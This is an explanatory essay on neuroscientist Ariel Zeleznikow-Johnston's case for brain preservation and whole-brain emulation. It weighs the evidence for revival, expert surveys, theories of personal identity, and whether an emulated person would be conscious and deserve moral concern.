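# Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston on whole-brain emulation, digital minds and AI

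## Two ways to revive a preserved brain

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston is an Australian neuroscientist who works in a consciousness laboratory at Monash University. His book *The Future Loves You* (2024) argues that medicine should preserve the brains of dying people so that later generations can try to bring them back. The two proposed methods, neither of which exists today, are whole-brain emulation and biological restoration. Emulation, also called uploading, would use a computer model that copies a particular brain's internal causal structure closely enough to respond as that brain would. Biological restoration would revive the original brain by reversing the preservation and repairing the damage.

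The proposal rests on a definition of death that differs from the legal one. In an interview on Clearer Thinking's *Should we try to live forever* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston describes death as the loss of personal identity, which happens when the brain structures that hold a person's memories, personality, goals and consciousness are gone. This may be long after the heart stops. He cares most about the connectome, the map of a brain's neurons and their connections. *Planet of the Living Dead*, Jeffries's review of the book, quotes its description of the connectome as "the physical manifestation of your personal identity". Zeleznikow-Johnston is an advocate as well as a researcher. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF Advisory Board* lists him as a member, and he writes the foundation's newsletter, *Preserving Hope*.

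### Why structure might be enough

A patient with terminal cancer might ask to be preserved. Within minutes of the declaration of death, a team would pump glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels of the brain. This process, called fixation, locks the tissue's molecules in place. The neurons stop firing and, by any ordinary test, the cells die. The brain's structure remains in great detail but does nothing, so anyone who argues that revival is possible needs a reason to think that structure alone is enough to preserve a person.

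Zeleznikow-Johnston finds that reason in an operation that hospitals already perform. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool the patient to about 18°C so they can repair vessels in the heart or brain. The heart stops, and electrodes on the scalp pick up no brain activity. The surgeons then have 45 to 60 minutes before they must rewarm the patient. He puts survival above 90%. Patients may lose some memory of the time around the operation, but they still know who they are, who their family is and why they went to hospital. If long-term memory needed continuous electrical activity, these patients would wake up without their long-term memories.

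Other evidence is consistent with this. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, point to avalanche victims who recovered after their hearts had stopped in the cold, and to nematode worms that kept a memory through cryopreservation. They do not expect short-term memory to survive preservation. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of*, add that blocking protein synthesis during or shortly after training disrupts a memory, but blocking it six or more days later does not impair recall.

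The operation supports only part of the argument, though. A cooled patient's cells are still alive, and on rewarming the patient's own biology restores brain activity from the preserved structure. A fixed brain can't do this, so someone would have to supply a substitute for that biology. It is also unclear which structures matter. In mature hippocampal neurons, dendritic spines (the small protrusions that receive many of a neuron's synapses) disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places on rewarming. If that happens in cooled patients too, their memories survive the temporary loss of structures where many neuroscientists would look for them.

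Jason Shepherd, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, made two objections in Salon's *Death seems “kind of arbitrary”*, having heard the book's premise but not read the book. One was that synapses change constantly, so a download would capture only a snapshot. Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that a conscious person's synapses do have dynamic properties, but that the static structure is enough to keep memories and personality, and he cited the cooled patients. This seems an adequate answer to the worry about snapshots, because a patient who wakes from the operation also resumes from a single state of the brain, and nobody considers the result deficient. It does not settle whether a scan would capture everything relevant in that state.

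Shepherd also objected that constant cellular and molecular signals between body and brain contribute to the sense of self, and he doubts that consciousness can exist without a body. The cooled patients don't resolve this objection, because they wake up in their own bodies. An emulation's builders would have to model those signals or replace them, and McKenzie and colleagues, in their 2024 review, suggest only a machine body or a digital one.

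### What fixation gains and what it costs

Cryonics organisations have traditionally relied on antifreeze compounds, which let tissue cool into a glass-like solid without forming ice. Fertility clinics store embryos this way for decades. Whole brains are harder to preserve because the compounds penetrate tissue poorly and pull water out of it. Zeleznikow-Johnston says that a brain treated with them shrinks by about 50%. The connections may all survive in the shrunken tissue, but researchers have had no good way to trace them. He has not signed up with the organisations that use antifreeze alone. He told Clearer Thinking that if he received a terminal diagnosis, he would probably go to a provider that uses fixatives.

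Fixatives avoid the shrinkage. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC) adds a fixative, glutaraldehyde, before the older method's antifreeze and storage at very low temperature. The Brain Preservation Foundation offered a prize for preserving a whole brain so well that its wiring could be followed in electron microscope images from synapse to cell without a break. ASC won with a rabbit brain in 2016 and with a pig brain in 2018. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) report in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* that, as of mid-2025, no method had reached that standard across an entire human brain. A human brain is larger, and present law lets the team start only after blood flow has stopped, by which time the tissue has begun to deteriorate and its vessels are harder to fill.

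Nobody knows how to undo fixation. Glutaraldehyde binds neighbouring molecules with chemical crosslinks throughout the brain. To reverse this, a machine would have to find each crosslink, recognise from its surroundings that it is artificial (living cells contain natural ones), cut it and remove the aldehyde. The 2024 review calls this impossible today and any such technology "quite far away". It also notes that enzymes in our own cells already repair crosslinks, so reversal would not break any law of physics.

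### Restoring the original brain

For the cancer patient, then, biological restoration depends on molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building atomically precise machines. One proposal would take the brain apart layer by layer, record where each molecule was, repair the molecules and put them back. A faster variant would build a new brain in the same pattern from new atoms. This blurs the distinction between the two routes, because the new brain would be biological but contain none of the original material.

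Salon's summary of the book mentions a similar idea, in which a new brain is grown from stem cells in a vat or built from a combination of grown tissue and computer. This would not strictly count as biological restoration. The brain's makers would first have to read the connectome out of the preserved brain, as they would for an emulation, and then find a way to impose trillions of connections on growing tissue.

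A different line of research aims at reversible preservation, in which doctors could rewarm the patient and restart the body. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 people who work in the preservation field when they expect it:

- For a whole laboratory animal, restored to long-lived health, 55% gave even odds by 2040–2050 or earlier.
- For a human patient, 79% gave even odds by 2070–2100 or earlier. Asked for a date of which they were 90% confident, 70% answered after 2100 or never.

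These forecasts cover only cryopreservation without fixatives. A breakthrough in 2060 would help people who die after that, but not a brain already crosslinked by fixation. Anyone who chooses fixation today gives up that route in exchange for better-preserved structure.

Zeleznikow-Johnston accepts the exchange with some discomfort. He said in the interview that uploading is "more likely to work", although it is generally not people's first choice. The 22 practitioners also favoured emulation. On average, they gave it a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier, compared with 53% for molecular nanotechnology and 23% for a less drastic kind of cell repair. Fourteen expected emulation to arrive first. These results are weak evidence, because the organisers recruited the respondents from the speakers at a biostasis conference and from professional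 networks, and several of the paper's authors run or work for preservation companies. The nine-point gap between emulation and nanotechnology is also small for a sample of 22 people.

### Emulating it, step by step

The procedure Zeleznikow-Johnston describes has four stages:

1. Scan the preserved brain, and perhaps the spinal cord, at close to nanometre resolution. An influential proposal is to embed the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each one with an electron microscope.
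2. Trace every neuron through the images to establish which cells connect to which, and identify the receptors at each connection, for instance whether they respond to glutamate, serotonin or dopamine.
3. Give each type of neuron its electrical properties, along with the rules by which its connections change, so that the model can go on learning.
4. Run the model, connected to a robot or to a virtual body.

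He compares this with running a Game Boy on a modern computer, where software reproduces what the old circuits did. The comparison makes the third stage look easier than it is. Engineers know how a Game Boy's components behave because people designed them. A fixed neuron is no longer active, so its behaviour has to be inferred, in practice from recordings of living cells of the same type in other brains. Much of the scientific dispute is about whether such general knowledge is good enough for one particular person. McKenzie, in *Why I'm not trying to freeze and revive a mouse*, expects the main bottleneck to be understanding how the brain works mechanistically.

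The first two stages are difficult because of their scale and cost. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons. Imaging it would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and human proofreading of the traced connections would cost another $7–21 billion. McKenzie expects advances in computation to make the proofreading much faster within five to ten years. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, more than a thousand times as many as a mouse brain. Slicing also destroys the original, so a patient's relatives could not try emulation first and keep the brain in reserve for biological restoration.

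### What the fly models have reached

Zeleznikow-Johnston cites the fruit fly as a sign that the steps can work. In October 2024 researchers published a map of all the roughly 150,000 neurons in a fly's brain and a low-fidelity model of that brain. When they stimulated the model's neurons for sugary tastes, the motor neurons that extend the fly's proboscis became active. The model's wiring produced this response without anyone programming it.

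In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the model covers over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. According to the company, contact with virtual sugar activates taste neurons and leads the fly to slow down, turn and feed, while signals from the antennae drive grooming. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded* (2026), under a sceptical headline, quotes the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, calling the simulated fly "a real uploaded animal". The brain model builds on the work published in 2024, and The Decoder notes that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body, when it made the announcement.

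"Uploaded" is too strong a word. Each neuron in the model is a simple unit that adds up incoming signals and fires at a threshold, which leaves out most of what the third stage requires. Feeding and grooming are also common to all flies. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues made this point about the 2024 model, noting that it reproduced instinct but gave no evidence about what an individual animal remembers. A relevant test would be to train a fly, preserve it, build the model and see whether the model retains what the fly learned.

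Meanwhile, the maps are improving. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presents a complete wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Muir (2026), at the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, writes that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human emulation "might happen in our lifetime".

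### What neuroscientists and physicians expect

There is no emulation to test, so expert opinion is the best available evidence on whether a fixed brain holds enough information. Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues sent a survey to scientists who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and to people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. The response rate was 12.1% among the engram researchers (33 people) and 7.3% among the conference group (279 people). The invitation offered $75 or $20 for completing the survey and described its topic only as the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people responded because they were enthusiastic about preservation. Some bias is still possible because more than nine in ten of those invited did not respond.

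The central question asked respondents to imagine an animal's brain, preserved by ASC under ideal conditions, and general recordings from other members of its species. They estimated the probability that someone could in theory use these to build an emulation that accurately reproduces the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40%. It rose to 62% when the scenario added detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells, made while it was alive. Many respondents evidently doubt that a brain's structure and general knowledge of the species are enough. The higher figure means little for the cancer patient, because no existing technique can record a living human brain in that way.

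The field is also more divided than a median shows. On the easier question of whether such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among the engram specialists and 50% in the conference group, though with so few specialists that difference could be chance.

Respondents then estimated when an emulation of at least one member of each species would exist:

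| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates are medians, and they are coarse because the form offered no year between 2095 and 2125. They are also two years old and predate Eon's fly. Zeleznikow-Johnston himself guesses that human emulation will come within the next century or so, and notes that AI researchers would generally give an earlier date.

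A patient's chance of revival depends on more than the 40% covers. In *How likely is brain preservation to work*, McKenzie lists the other conditions: the actual procedure must come close enough to the ideal one, the brain must stay preserved, civilisation must last and develop the technology, and someone must choose to use it on this particular person. He warns against simply multiplying the probabilities, because good evidence that preservation works would also bring in money, better organisations and more research. McKenzie, who works for a preservation provider, thinks the practical side is the most likely to fail, because people die alone or far from a preservation team, or a medical examiner sections the brain.

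Physicians are more doubtful than the neuroscientists. In October 2025, 334 US doctors gave a median estimate of 25.5% for the probability that preservation under ideal conditions retains enough neural information for future revival. About 47% found revival by this route somewhat or very implausible, while 28% found it plausible. The neuroscientists answered a different question, so the two medians are not strictly comparable. Zeleznikow-Johnston puts the probability of emulation above his colleagues' 40%, and gives present techniques a "double-digit percentage chance" of making revival possible.

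The neuroscientists were also told to disregard moral and philosophical considerations, and the survey defined an emulation purely by its internal causal structure and behaviour. A respondent could therefore have answered 100% while believing that the patient was dead and the emulation was a different person.

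## Would the emulation be the same person?

Zeleznikow-Johnston said in Let's Talk SciComm's *Interview with neuroscientist and author Dr Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston* that many neuroscientists he meets at conferences or in the pub agree that someone could probably upload a well-preserved brain one day. They then ask whether the result would be the same person.

Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, asked him a hard version of the question in August 2025. Suppose a team preserves a dying patient's brain. In the distant future, someone scans it and runs an emulation. Much later, doctors learn to reverse the preservation, and the original brain wakes up as well. Greenberg thought most people would say the revived brain has the stronger claim to be the patient.

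His case needs a scanner that leaves the brain intact, which slicing would not do. The puzzle itself is much older than scanners. In 1775 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid asked whether an intelligent being made from the materials of his brain, centuries later, would be him, and whether two or three such beings would all be him. His letter appears in an essay excerpt that C C posted as *If I teleport from Mars, does the original me get destroyed?*

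### The rival theories

Two things can be exactly alike without being the same thing. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. So an emulation could resemble the patient in every respect and still not be the patient. Theories of personal identity are attempts to explain what more is needed for the two to be the same person.

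Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers. It included a question about a teleporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter. The last column shows how supporters of each theory answered it.

| Theory | What survival requires | Philosophers who accept or lean towards it | Teleporter: survival / death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Memories and other mental states continue in the right way | 34% | 67% / 22% |
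| Biological | The brain or living body survives intact | 17% | 12% / 70% |
| Further-fact | Something beyond physical and psychological continuity | 12% | 33% / 47% |

The survey did not ask about uploading, and support for it could well be lower, since a teleporter at least produces a living brain.

The biological theory implies that only the revived brain in Greenberg's case is the patient, while the psychological theory implies that both the brain and the emulation have a claim. A fourth theory holds that a person survives as their "closest continuer", the later individual most closely related to them. On this theory, the emulation might live for decades as the patient and then stop being the patient because doctors in another building had revived the brain. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside events in this way.

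### The replacement argument

Zeleznikow-Johnston holds the psychological view and says he is "quite confident" in it. His argument for uploading, as he gives it across his interviews, has these steps:

1. People survive the replacement of the material in their brains. He says that the proteins in brain cells and their connections turn over every six weeks to a few months.
2. People survive breaks in consciousness, such as sleep, anaesthesia and deep hypothermia.
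3. People survive when artificial parts take over a function, from dentures and artificial hearts to brain implants that control some movements.
4. What continues through all of these changes, and makes someone the same person, is memory, personality and goals.
5. An accurate emulation would keep the patient's memory, personality and goals.
6. The emulation would therefore be the patient.

Protein turnover rules out only the view that a person must keep the same matter to survive, which Chalmers doubts anyone holds. A biological theorist can accept the turnover because living things normally replace their material while remaining the same organism. Sleep and deep cooling show that survival doesn't require an unbroken stream of consciousness, but in both cases the same brain wakes up.

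Neural prostheses are a closer precedent for uploading. On the podcast Don't Be Caught Dead, Zeleznikow-Johnston described uploading as the technology of neural prostheses taken to its "ultimate conclusion". Today's implants partly restore movement or speech after an injury, but the user's childhood memories remain in their own brain.

The fourth step is the weakest. In all of his everyday examples, the brain continues along with memory and personality, so the examples can't show whether someone remains the same person because of their brain or because of their memory and personality.

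A brain injury can change someone's psychology while the brain stays alive. Zeleznikow-Johnston mentions Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker who survived a metal rod passing through the front left side of his brain. Some who knew him said he was no longer Gage. Zeleznikow-Johnston accepts that the evidence for this is thin. Most of it comes from the doctor who treated Gage, and later records show that Gage was employed. Zeleznikow-Johnston also said in The Doctor's Art's *Abolishing Death* that the amount of damage needed to lose a person lies on a "blurry continuum".

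Even if Gage's case were well documented, it would prove only that people cannot survive without their psychology. Uploading depends on a different claim, that a person goes wherever their psychology goes. The classic support for this comes from John Locke, who in the seventeenth century imagined a prince and a cobbler exchanging souls along with their memories. As the New Statesman retells it, Locke concluded that the prince would now be in the cobbler's body. Many people share this intuition, but Locke's case is imaginary and never produces two people with the prince's psychology.

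The fifth step depends on the quality of the scan, which is a question for neuroscience. It may also depend on the rest of the body. Zeleznikow-Johnston would prefer to preserve the whole body because it influences memory and personality, although he thinks the head would probably be enough.

### From replacing a brain to copying it

Chalmers gives a more careful argument that a person could survive the move from a brain to a computer. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any one of these operations kills him, so after 100 months, when his brain is wholly artificial, he should still be Dave. The surgeons could also replace his brain over hours, minutes or seconds, and eventually all at once. It is difficult to say why this last increase in speed should be fatal.

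An opponent can reply that the intermediate stages matter. Most people would say that a ship survives if shipwrights replace its planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers considers this the best reply, though he doubts that ships are a good guide to people.

Greenberg's case is harder still, because a scan that leaves the brain in storage replaces nothing. Chalmers uses a similar case to argue against uploading, in which a machine copies Dave into a computer and leaves him unharmed. The natural view is that Dave is still the man with the body, who keeps his possessions and friends, and that the computer is running a copy. If the copy is not Dave while his brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn the copy into Dave.

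Chalmers finds both arguments suggestive but notes that they cannot both be sound. He leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive upload, but he would hesitate before undergoing one. He is reasonably confident of survival only if the uploading is gradual, with neurons replaced one at a time while the brain works. That is little help to someone whose brain is already chemically fixed, because doctors would first have to restore the brain biologically, which would itself revive the patient.

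### Two copies of one patient

Although he calls the scenario "really weird", Zeleznikow-Johnston accepts that several copies could exist and would all be the same person, at least until their memories and personalities had diverged enough.

To defend his view, he distinguishes consciousness at a moment from a person who exists over time. Each experience happens to some subject in some place. He might have been in a different room a few minutes before the interview and would be somewhere else later, yet everyone counts these moments as belonging to one person. He thinks the psychological links that join these moments could also join experiences that happen in different places at the same time.

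This helps with Greenberg's example, in which someone copies him in his sleep and pricks the copy with a pin. Greenberg would feel nothing. Zeleznikow-Johnston can agree, because the sleeper and the copy have separate experiences. On his view, one person could be in pain in one room and comfortable in the next at the same time, just as one person can be in pain on Monday and comfortable on Tuesday.

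Divergence is a bigger problem, because if two copies are one person, it is hard to see how different memories could make them two. Suppose the emulation has been running for eighty years when the original brain wakes up. The emulation has had a second career and made new friends, while the revived patient's latest memories are of the hospice. By Zeleznikow-Johnston's test, they are probably now different people. But each continues the dying patient much as, in his own example, a 50-year-old continues the person they were in their 20s.

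His premises seem to imply, though he has not said so, that the emulation and the person who has just woken up are both the patient but are different people from each other. Strict identity doesn't allow this, because if each of them is the patient, they are also the same person as each other. He seems to use "same person" to mean something that comes in degrees, closer to continuity than to strict identity.

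Greenberg also suggested that if every copy is equally you, you should not care which one someone tortures. Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that before the duplication he would be indifferent, because each future copy would continue him equally well. Afterwards, the copy facing torture would not be indifferent, since it would feel the pain. He added that nobody should torture copies or kill off branches in any case. This answer is sensible, but it means that after the split each copy has its own future to worry about, even while the copies still count as one person.

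David Skrbina, a philosopher who has written on panpsychism, objects on these grounds. He told Salon that a copy with all his memories might fool his family, but there would still be "two beings, two conscious entities, not one". Luke Roelofs, a philosopher of mind at New York University, asked whether the consciousness in a revived brain would be his own or a new one that resembled it. Neither of them had read the book, and nor had Shepherd.

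Zeleznikow-Johnston can accept Skrbina's claim that there would be two conscious entities, but they disagree about whether the two can be one person. Roelofs's question is harder to answer because it arises even when there is only one successor. In Salon, Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that an upload would probably be conscious, which leaves open whose consciousness it would be. He answered more fully in the Greenberg interview that psychological continuity is what makes later experiences one's own, but someone who shares Roelofs's worry wants a reason to believe that.

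### What he conceded

Zeleznikow-Johnston first told Greenberg that the digital and biological versions would have "equal claims to being me". Greenberg then described a shorter version of the biological case, in which a doctor injects preservatives into your brain and reverses them with an antidote five minutes later. We would have very strong reasons to think that the person who wakes up is you. Concluding the same about an emulation made from a scan requires more philosophical steps, any of which could be wrong.

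Zeleznikow-Johnston accepted this and said he had misspoken in suggesting that the two were equally probable, because the philosophy or the science could be wrong, or something could change during the upload. He gives "quite high credence" to both versions being him. Despite conceding this uncertainty, he still thinks that if the psychological view is right and the copy is accurate, the emulation is as much the patient as the revived brain is.

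Greenberg went further and argued that every existing theory faces strong objections, so he would leave the question open. Zeleznikow-Johnston thinks that working through cases such as brain damage, teleporters and duplicates can justify reasonable confidence. The cases rule out some theories, but philosophers still have not settled on one.

### Parfit's way out

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that survival need not involve identity. What matters, in his view, is a relation he called R, roughly the continuity of memories, intentions and character. A person can have this relation to two successors but cannot be identical to both. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply available to defenders of uploading when the original brain survives. In Greenberg's case, the patient would survive as both the emulation and the revived brain without being identical to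 either.

Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, set out Parfit's argument that identity can't be what makes it rational to care especially about our own future, as we normally assume it is. A copy of me could be someone else and still give me just as much reason for special concern. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a person about to die has a living replica. Parfit (1987) says of the replica that it is "fairly clear that he is not me", because their lives overlap. He accepts that most people in this position would find their prospects nearly as bad as ordinary death, but he thinks they would be wrong.

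Zeleznikow-Johnston would call the replica the same person, at least for a while. His definition of death also relies on identity, whereas Parfit claims that identity is not what we should care about. Their views are close enough that a follower of Parfit could keep most of the book's case for preservation and redefine death as the loss of the psychological continuity that matters. Zeleznikow-Johnston's indifference before duplication already fits Parfit's position well, because he bases it on each copy's continuity with the original.

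The change would make the case for preservation harder to defend. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that people who think it is enough for a psychological pattern to survive must explain why anyone should want to survive that way. Zeleznikow-Johnston supports his case for preservation with surveys in which about 70% of hospice patients report a strong will to live. Those patients presumably want to wake up themselves, and Parfit would have to persuade them that a successor connected to them by relation R is just as good.

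Some philosophers who accept part of Parfit's reasoning would still deny that a person could survive as an emulation. Otsuka (2017) argues in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming* that a person about to divide can rationally expect to have the experiences of the resulting people, but nobody can rationally expect to have a replica's experiences. An emulation made from a scan looks much more like a replica than one half of a divided person.

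Patients would have to take a position on this before they died. Chalmers points out that people who arrange preservation can leave instructions about what to do with their brains as technology develops. Someone who agrees with Zeleznikow-Johnston can authorise slicing their brain for scanning, while someone who holds the biological view should forbid any scan that destroys the brain and accept that the technology to repair a chemically fixed brain may never arrive.

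## Would an emulated person be conscious, and what would we owe them?

Suppose the cancer patient authorised the slicing, and the emulation works. It recognises the patient's daughter, tells the patient's old jokes and remembers the diagnosis. When the daughter asks whether it feels anything, it says yes. That answer is weak evidence of consciousness, because an emulation that accurately copied the patient's behaviour would say yes whether or not it was conscious.

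Zeleznikow-Johnston gave Salon the usual working definition of consciousness, that a being is conscious if it feels like something to be that being, but objected that the definition is subjective and first-person. Consciousness matters to his account of survival as well as to ethics. He told Clearer Thinking that when we care about personal identity, we care that the future person will be conscious as we are now: "That's what it means to survive." By that standard, a patient would not survive as an emulation that had all their memories but no experiences.

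### What he has said about conscious uploads

In December 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston told Salon that an upload "would probably be conscious" in the way a biological human is. He described functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, as very common among philosophers and neuroscientists.

By August 2025 he was more guarded. He told Greenberg he was confident about the psychological view of identity but "quite a lot more ambiguous" about every theory of consciousness, and about whether an upload or any other entity with particular functions would be conscious. Consciousness scientists, including his own colleagues, disagree about whether consciousness depends on function or structure. People might one day restore someone's behaviour and psychology and still not know whether the result was conscious, which he called "a big problem". Even so,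 he saw a "strong argument" that a high-fidelity emulation of his own brain would be conscious as he is.

These statements are consistent, since he said only "probably" and had also told Salon that there was no good consensus on how consciousness arises. But in 2024 he gave functionalism as his reason, and by 2025 he was treating it as one contested theory among several. His later support is also limited to accurate copies. He said it would be unclear whether a bad copy of Greenberg's brain was conscious at all, or whether it felt pain as Greenberg does.

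### Replacing neurons one at a time

He did not spell out the strong argument in that interview. The best-known argument for the same conclusion comes from Chalmers, who starts by acknowledging that nobody knows how either a silicon system or a system of neurons could be conscious. He sees no difference in principle between them that would favour neurons.

His argument again uses gradual replacement, this time neuron by neuron. A tiny device learns how one neuron responds to every input and then replaces it, and more devices follow until no neurons are left. Each replacement is perfect, so the person behaves normally throughout and keeps saying they are conscious. Their consciousness must vanish at some point, fade gradually or stay.

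If consciousness vanishes suddenly as the surgeons replace neurons, then replacing one particular neuron must end a full mental life. But the surgeons could replace that neuron in ten smaller parts. Consciousness would then either fade across the ten replacements or vanish with one of them, and the surgeons could divide that part further. Sudden loss would therefore require a full mental life to depend on a tiny part of one cell.

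If consciousness fades, the patient might see only in black and white at the halfway stage. They would still describe a sunset's colours correctly and sincerely believe nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person whose mind is working normally could be so wrong about their own experience. He concludes that the patient would remain conscious throughout, and that a complete emulation would therefore be conscious too.

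On this view, consciousness depends on a system's pattern of cause and effect, whatever the system is made of. Chalmers thinks simulated consciousness would be real consciousness, just as a simulated computer really is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

The argument makes fading look unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because people can be badly mistaken about what they experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind from brain damage but insist that they can see. Their case is only loosely similar, because they also walk into furniture, whereas the half-replaced patient would make no mistakes.

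Chalmers's argument also has a more practical limit, because it assumes perfect replacements. He accepts that no program could duplicate a neuron if part of what it does cannot be computed. Emulations made from fixed brains would also rely partly on general knowledge of neurons, so his argument might well not apply to the first ones.

Functionalism is the most popular theory among philosophers of mind, but only 36% of them accepted or leaned towards it in a 2020 survey cited in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025).

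### When the hardware matters

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, gives a different answer. Tononi starts from the observation that each experience is a unified whole and infers that whatever physically produces it must be unified too. The theory measures this unity with a quantity called phi. Roughly, a researcher would work out how much a system's present state constrains its past and future states, then how much of that constraint would be lost under each way of cutting the system into parts. Phi is the loss from the cut that makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, phi is zero and, according to the theory, the system as a whole has no experience.

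The calculation applies to the physical machine, not the program running on it. A brain should score highly because it is full of feedback loops. In an ordinary processor, each transistor directly affects only a few others, in steps set by a clock, so the hardware divides into small parts that have little effect on one another. The chip's causal structure is much the same whether it is running the patient's emulation or a spreadsheet. By this measure, the emulation could joke with the patient's daughter without feeling anything.

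Chalmers allows the new parts in his thought experiment to be either circuits sitting where the neurons were or processes on a computer that communicates with the brain by radio. A functionalist sees no important difference between the two. According to integrated information theory, however, circuits wired together like the original neurons could keep the patient conscious, while moving the work to an ordinary computer would gradually eliminate consciousness with no outward sign. Supporters of the theory accept this result, which Chalmers finds incredible. Critics also point out that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a high phi while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi has agreed that such a grid would be conscious.

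Zeleznikow-Johnston does not name this theory in either interview, but his remark about function and structure describes the dispute well. If the theory is right, the patient should leave instructions about the machine as well as the scan. Neuromorphic hardware, whose physical circuits imitate neurons, would be a better choice than a conventional computer. Some experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed also favoured it, because it might replicate a brain's functions, whereas a program arguably only simulates them.

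On other theorists' views, no chip would help. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth takes seriously the possibility that consciousness depends on being a living organism. Someone with this view can reject Chalmers's first step. A neuron's signalling is closely tied to the processes that keep the cell alive, so a device that did everything a neuron does might have to be a living cell. The patient would then have to rely on biological restoration.

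### Why a revived brain is the safer case

Skrbina, one of the philosophers Salon consulted, is a panpsychist and holds that all matter has some element of mind. Zeleznikow-Johnston is "not the most sympathetic" to this view because of the combination problem. If every electron and molecule in his head has a little consciousness of its own, it is unclear how these combine into the single experience he has.

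The same problem makes it hard for a panpsychist to predict whether an emulation would be conscious. On that view, the computer's atoms would each have a little experience, but those experiences might or might not combine into one mind.

This difficulty doesn't arise for a revived brain. Hedda Hassel Mørch, a philosopher at Inland Norway University of Applied Sciences, told Salon that most theories tie consciousness to the brain and disagree only about how and why. If doctors returned a preserved brain to roughly its earlier physical state, consciousness should come back. A panpsychist can expect this without solving the combination problem, because whatever combined before would combine again.

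Her point applies to a brain that has already been revived, but reviving a chemically fixed brain is the hard part. The patient has to weigh a better chance of revival against a better chance of being conscious afterwards. The preservation practitioners gave emulation a 62% chance of ever working and molecular nanotechnology 53%. Assuming a brain restored by nanotechnology would certainly be conscious, emulation is the better choice only if an emulation's chance of being conscious is above about 85% (53 divided by 62).

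Caviola and Saad's experts were close to that line, with a median probability of 88% (mean 81%) that some brain simulations could in principle have experiences. None of these numbers is strong evidence, and the claim that some simulations could have experiences is weaker than the claim that a particular one does. Still, they suggest that emulation's technical lead is too small to decide the matter for someone with serious doubts about functionalism. Doubts about whether the emulation would be the same person would further strengthen the case for the biological route.

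### Harming and deleting copies

Zeleznikow-Johnston's objection to torturing copies is easy to explain, since a conscious copy would feel the torture. He also opposed "killing off branches" but gave no reason, and that objection is harder to justify under his theory of identity, on which the person survives as long as another copy keeps running.

His premises suggest that deleting a copy is worse the further it has diverged from the others. Deleting one an hour after duplication would erase an hour of the person's memories, much as some patients lose memories from around the time of deep-cooling surgery. Deleting one that had lived for eighty years, with its own career and friends, would end a life that no other copy continues. He would need a further reason to condemn the early deletion as well, such as the copy's own wish to carry on.

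All of this assumes that the copy can feel. If nobody can show that it can, caution is an obvious policy, since wrongly treating the patient's emulation as a tool could mean torturing or killing someone, while wrongly treating it as a person mostly wastes money and computing power. Autonomy is another possible basis for moral status, which a being has if it is owed concern for its own sake. Qureshi and Wiblin, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, describe the idea that we should not interfere with a being that can reflect rationally on its goals and direct its own existence, even if it has no capacity for welfare. The emulation would seem to qualify, because it would have the patient's goals and could argue for them. Mogensen suspects, however, that genuine autonomy may require consciousness, in which case we would still need to know whether the emulation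 is conscious.

Chalmers expects daily life to convince most people that uploads are conscious. Once friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and behave normally, he thinks few people will seriously believe they lack consciousness, and people will extend the same trust to complete uploads. This is a forecast about what people will believe, and a machine that felt nothing could convince them just as easily.

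### Reviving the patient or creating someone new

Shortly before his book came out, Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote in an online discussion that the ethical case for preservation seems very different on two views of welfare. On a total view, the amount of happiness matters, but not whose it is. On a person-affecting view, it matters that particular people have good lives, so it would be bad if everyone on Earth disappeared and equally happy strangers took their place. The two views could therefore disagree about whether a future hospital with computing power for one more mind should run a patient's emulation or create a new mind that would be at least as happy. He thought that most people lean towards the person-affecting view and effective altruists towards the total view. He said that his book did not cover the question and that he would like to see a formal analysis.

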